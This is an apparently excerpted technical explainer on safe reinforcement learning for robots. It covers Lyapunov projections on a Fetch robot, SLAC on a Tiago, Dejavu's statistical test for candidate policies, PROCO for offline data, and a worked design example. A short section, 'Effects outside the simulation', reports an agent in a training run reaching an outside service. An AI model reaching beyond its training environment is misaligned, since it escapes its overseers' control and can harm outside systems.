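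*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports transferring policies to a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone, again without further learning on the robots. Its method guarantees that if the first policy is safe, the constraint violation stays within a bound throughout training with high probability, and that if the first policy is unsafe, the violation falls towards that bound during training. The robots received finished policies, so these experiments tested the transfer but not the guarantee.

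### The Fetch robot in an office

Chow and colleagues proposed their Lyapunov methods for continuous actions partly for use on real robots, and their navigation study ends with an experiment on one. The robot must drive, without a map, to a goal it cannot see at the start. It senses the goal's relative position and speed, and the distance to the nearest obstacle in 64 directions, up to five metres away. It controls its forward speed and turning rate. The reward depends on the distance to the goal, and the constraint cost increases with the robot's speed during collisions.

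Chow and colleagues trained the robot in a simplified simulator, in a 22 by 18 metre space based on a real office plan. Each episode had 100 steps at five steps per second, with random noise in the sensors and motor commands. Goals were 5 to 10 metres away. They compared ordinary DDPG, its Lagrangian version, and the two Lyapunov versions, one of which projects the policy's parameters and the other each action. They used 50 training runs and counted an attempt as successful if the robot reached the goal before its collisions used up the constraint's limit.

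The Lyapunov versions succeeded more often than the others. Ordinary DDPG often got closer to the goal but broke the limit more, while the Lagrangian version zigzagged, collided more and varied more between runs. All four methods ended training with an average cost above the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this to errors in the neural networks and randomness in the task, and suggest that the limit may have been too strict. The experiment therefore supports using the projections to reduce collisions, but not to keep the cost within a limit.

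They then tested the policies in a simulated building of 60 by 47 metres, with goals up to 15 metres away. Success fell with distance for every method, but the Lyapunov versions still succeeded more often and collided less.

Finally, Chow and colleagues installed the action-projection policy on a Fetch robot, which weighs 150 kilograms and can reach 7 kilometres per hour. The robot drove about 500 metres through an everyday office, completing 12 tasks five times each. It avoided furniture and people who walked into its path, and stopped several times when it found no clear way through. It also wobbled, which it had not done in simulation. They think the wheels were slipping on the floor, which had not occurred in training.

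Neither version reports any learning on the robot. The 2019 version by Chow and colleagues says that safety during training matters for this application because, in practice, engineers run intermediate policies on the real robot to gather more data. But neither version reports how many such policies ran, how much data they gathered or how often they collided. The office test thus concerns the transfer of one finished policy, with no measured collision cost and no second method for comparison. At top speed, the robot could cover 500 metres in under five minutes. The test shows that a policy trained off-policy in simulation can drive a heavy robot through an office, and the wobbling shows that the simulator was wrong in at least one respect.

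### Learning that continues on the robot

Some tasks are too hard to simulate well, so learning has to continue on the real system. *SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) lists sponges, marker traces and poured water as things that are hard to simulate. The robot in that paper, a Tiago with two arms on a wheeled base, had to wipe marks off a whiteboard and clear a table.

SLAC uses the simulator to learn a set of movements instead of a finished policy. In 10 million simulated steps, a network learns to turn abstract commands, such as one for the position of the base and another for contact with the board, into motor signals. The simulator penalises collisions, excessive force, large actions and sudden changes of action, so the network learns to avoid them. It contains no marks to wipe and no reward for wiping. On the real robot, an off-policy algorithm based on SAC then learns which commands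 to give. It has 30,000 steps, or 50 minutes, for each task and reuses its stored data many times.

Hu and colleagues compared SLAC with three alternatives: learning from scratch on the robot, fine-tuning on the robot with data from a simulated version of the task, and using a simulator-trained policy without further learning. The table gives the number of unsafe events during training on the real robot and, in brackets, the number of successes in ten attempts afterwards.

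| Task | SLAC | From scratch | Fine-tuning | No real learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whiteboard | 1 (9) | 8 (0) | 34 (4) | – (2) |
| Whiteboard with obstacle | 4 (8) | 22 (0) | 37 (2) | – (2) |
| Table with tray | 0 (9) | 6 (0) | 26 (3) | – (4) |
| Table with bag | 0 (7) | 9 (0) | 33 (0) | – (0) |

Over the four tasks, fine-tuning caused 130 unsafe events in 200 minutes, nearly three times as many as learning from scratch. Simulated experience therefore doesn't necessarily make learning on the real robot safer. The fine-tuned robot may have caused more unsafe events because it already reached for the board and the table, where it could press too hard, while the untrained robot rarely reached either. SLAC caused five unsafe events, probably because its penalties had removed many dangerous movements before training on the real robot began.

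SLAC has no cost limit and no theorem about the learning period. Its penalties are only as good as the simulated collisions that produced them. Another approach uses known conditions on the robot's state to restrict its actions. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds on one such method, ATACOM, which engineers have used to fine-tune policies on a real air hockey robot.

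### Testing a new policy before it runs

The method of Tangri and Calliess, Dejavu, allows learning to continue after deployment but keeps untested policies off the real system. A safe baseline policy π does the real work while a simulator trains a candidate π̃. Dejavu then estimates the candidate's real cost from the baseline's episodes, using the identity

J_C(π̃) = E[ Σₜ ρ₀ρ₁…ρₜ · cₜ ], with ρᵢ = π̃(aᵢ|sᵢ)/π(aᵢ|sᵢ)

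CPO uses the same ratio, but only for the current action, so it ignores how a new policy changes the states the robot reaches. Multiplying the ratios for all the actions so far also corrects for this change. In the side-passage example, the current policy gets stuck in 1% of episodes. The candidate is 1.75 times as likely to make each of the two choices that lead there, so each of these episodes has a weight of 1.75², or 3.06. The estimate is 0.01 × 3.06 × 1,000 = 30.6 contacts, which equals the candidate's true cost, whereas CPO's surrogate gave 25.

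A finite number of episodes gives only a rough estimate, so Dejavu needs a margin for chance. It uses a betting argument:

1. Start with a capital of 1 and bet that the candidate's cost is below the limit.
2. After each baseline episode, multiply the capital by 1 + λ(m − Y), where Y is the weighted cost, m is the limit, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ is the size of the bet.
3. Deploy the candidate if the capital reaches 1/α.

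If the candidate's true cost is at or above the limit, the capital is not expected to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The designer can therefore check after every batch and stop as soon as the candidate passes. Checking repeatedly with an ordinary confidence interval would raise the chance of a false pass.

A robot that keeps learning needs many such tests, and if each had a 1% risk, the bound on the total risk would reach 100% after 100 tests. Dejavu instead divides a fixed total risk among the tests in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. In the experiments this total was 7.5%, with another 2.5% for the risk that the first policy was unsafe. The probability that all deployed policies are feasible is therefore at least 90%, however inaccurate the simulator is.

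The theorem assumes independent episodes, an environment that doesn't change, a known upper limit on the weights, and candidates chosen without looking at the data used to test them. The limit on the weights forces candidates to stay close to the baseline. With a KL divergence of 0.01 at each step, which is the size of CPO's trust region, typical weights after 1,000 steps would vary by a factor of nearly 90. To keep most weights below 3, the divergence has to be about 80 times smaller.

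The test can also take a long time. Suppose the limit is 25 contacts per episode, the candidate's true average is 20, and no weight exceeds 3. Tangri and Calliess's lower bound then implies that the first test needs at least 4,700 baseline episodes on average, or five and a half days of driving at ten steps per second. They acknowledge that the need for data is the method's main limitation.

Dejavu was tested on three tasks, with 20 training runs each, using one simulator for training and another as the "real" system. The training simulator was deliberately made too optimistic. Dejavu kept to its promised level of safety in all three tasks. SPiDR was also safe, but it earned less reward and needed a penalty tuned for each task. CPO, which learned directly in the "real" environment, earned the most reward but frequently deployed policies that exceeded the safety limit. An older method, which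 also tests each candidate policy but learns only from real data, was safe but hardly improved. These results support Dejavu's statistics, but its assumptions have not yet been confirmed on a physical robot.

### Effects outside the simulation

A crash in a physics simulator does no real damage, but an agent that issues commands to software may be able to affect other systems while it trains. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent in a training run had reached an outside service. None of the experiments described here tests whether a cost limit would prevent such an event. If the training environment is connected to outside systems, a constraint violation during training can do real harm, so the argument that violations in simulation are harmless no longer applies.

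### Learning from fixed data

A designer who has neither a good simulator nor permission to experiment can use existing records, perhaps from human operators or an older controller. Offline reinforcement learning, the extreme case of off-policy learning, trains a policy from these records without running any policy, so the training itself causes no violations. The critic can make the same errors as with a replay buffer, but no new episodes arrive to correct them. Most methods therefore keep the new policy close to the one that produced the data. Some also raise the cost estimates of doubtful actions, and others imitate the recorded actions but give more weight to those with low cost.

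Learning from recorded data is harder when the operators were careful. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* that such records contain few or no violations, so a cost critic has few or no examples of danger. Suppose an operator stops the robot whenever it drives at a crate too fast to brake. The record ends just before the collision, with a cost of zero, and the algorithm learns that driving fast near crates is safe. Xue and colleagues call such states "safe but infeasible" because the robot has not yet broken the constraint, but no action can prevent it from doing so.

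Their method, PROCO, generates the missing violations:

1. It trains several models on the records to predict the next state.
2. A large language model turns a written description of the constraint into a cost function, with instructions to be more cautious than the description. PROCO checks this function against the safe records and, if available, up to 100 unsafe ones.
3. PROCO runs the policy inside the learned models, keeps the imagined episodes that end in a violation, and uses them to work out which recorded states lead to danger.

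The extra caution helps because the models' errors grow with each step they predict. If the cost function also marks the 30 centimetres around a crate as unsafe, the models can predict fewer steps and still show when a robot can no longer stop in time.

In tests on Safety Gymnasium, Xue and colleagues found that adding PROCO to existing offline algorithms reduced constraint violations. However, the learned models are themselves a simulator, so safety again depends on the simulator's accuracy. The strongest version of the theory requires the true next state always to be among the models' predictions, which Xue and colleagues acknowledge is rarely the case. The new policy also remains untested on the real system until its first episode there.

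### A choice for the robot in the cluttered room

Suppose the designer has a reasonable simulator of the room and wants to stay within the limit of 25 contacts per episode. In simulation, only the finished policy has to meet the limit, so PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier and plenty of on-policy data is a sensible choice. The designer should vary the floor, add a penalty like SPiDR's and train to a limit of perhaps 15, which leaves a margin of ten contacts for the simulator's errors. The designer can then run thousands of simulated test episodes to measure both the average number of contacts and the number on the worst floor.

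The safety guarantee must cover the first policy run on the real robot, and simulation can't provide that guarantee. The robot should start with the most cautious policy available, such as a slow hand-designed controller or the simulator-trained policy at reduced speed, and make no updates while the designer counts its contacts. These data are on-policy, so the designer can estimate the average number of contacts without a critic. If stopping is safe, an emergency stop can make this test much shorter. Without one, an episode can contain 1,000 contacts, and by the same lower bound it takes at least 720 episodes on average, or 20 hours, to show with 97.5% confidence that a policy averaging 15 contacts per episode is within the limit. If the robot stops at the 50th contact, the minimum falls to about 18 episodes, or half an hour. The stop also limits each episode to 50 contacts if the policy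 is unsafe.

Off-policy learning suits later fine-tuning because real episodes are too valuable to discard. The designer can train a new candidate on some of the stored episodes and test it on the rest, which keeps the candidate independent of its test data. The cost critic may still underestimate costs, but its errors then lead mostly to failed tests instead of unsafe driving. With the emergency stop, the candidate that averages 20 contacts needs a minimum of about 200 episodes instead of 4,700.

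Over those 200 episodes, a baseline that averages 15 contacts per episode makes 3,000 contacts. If contacts within the limit are harmless, it is reasonable to accept them in return for a guarantee. If every contact does damage, an hour of direct learning with a restricted set of movements, as in SLAC, may do less harm in total, although it has no theoretical guarantee. If a single contact could injure someone, neither option is acceptable, because both allow contacts. The designer then needs a safeguard that works in every state, such as a speed limit low enough that the robot can always stop in time.
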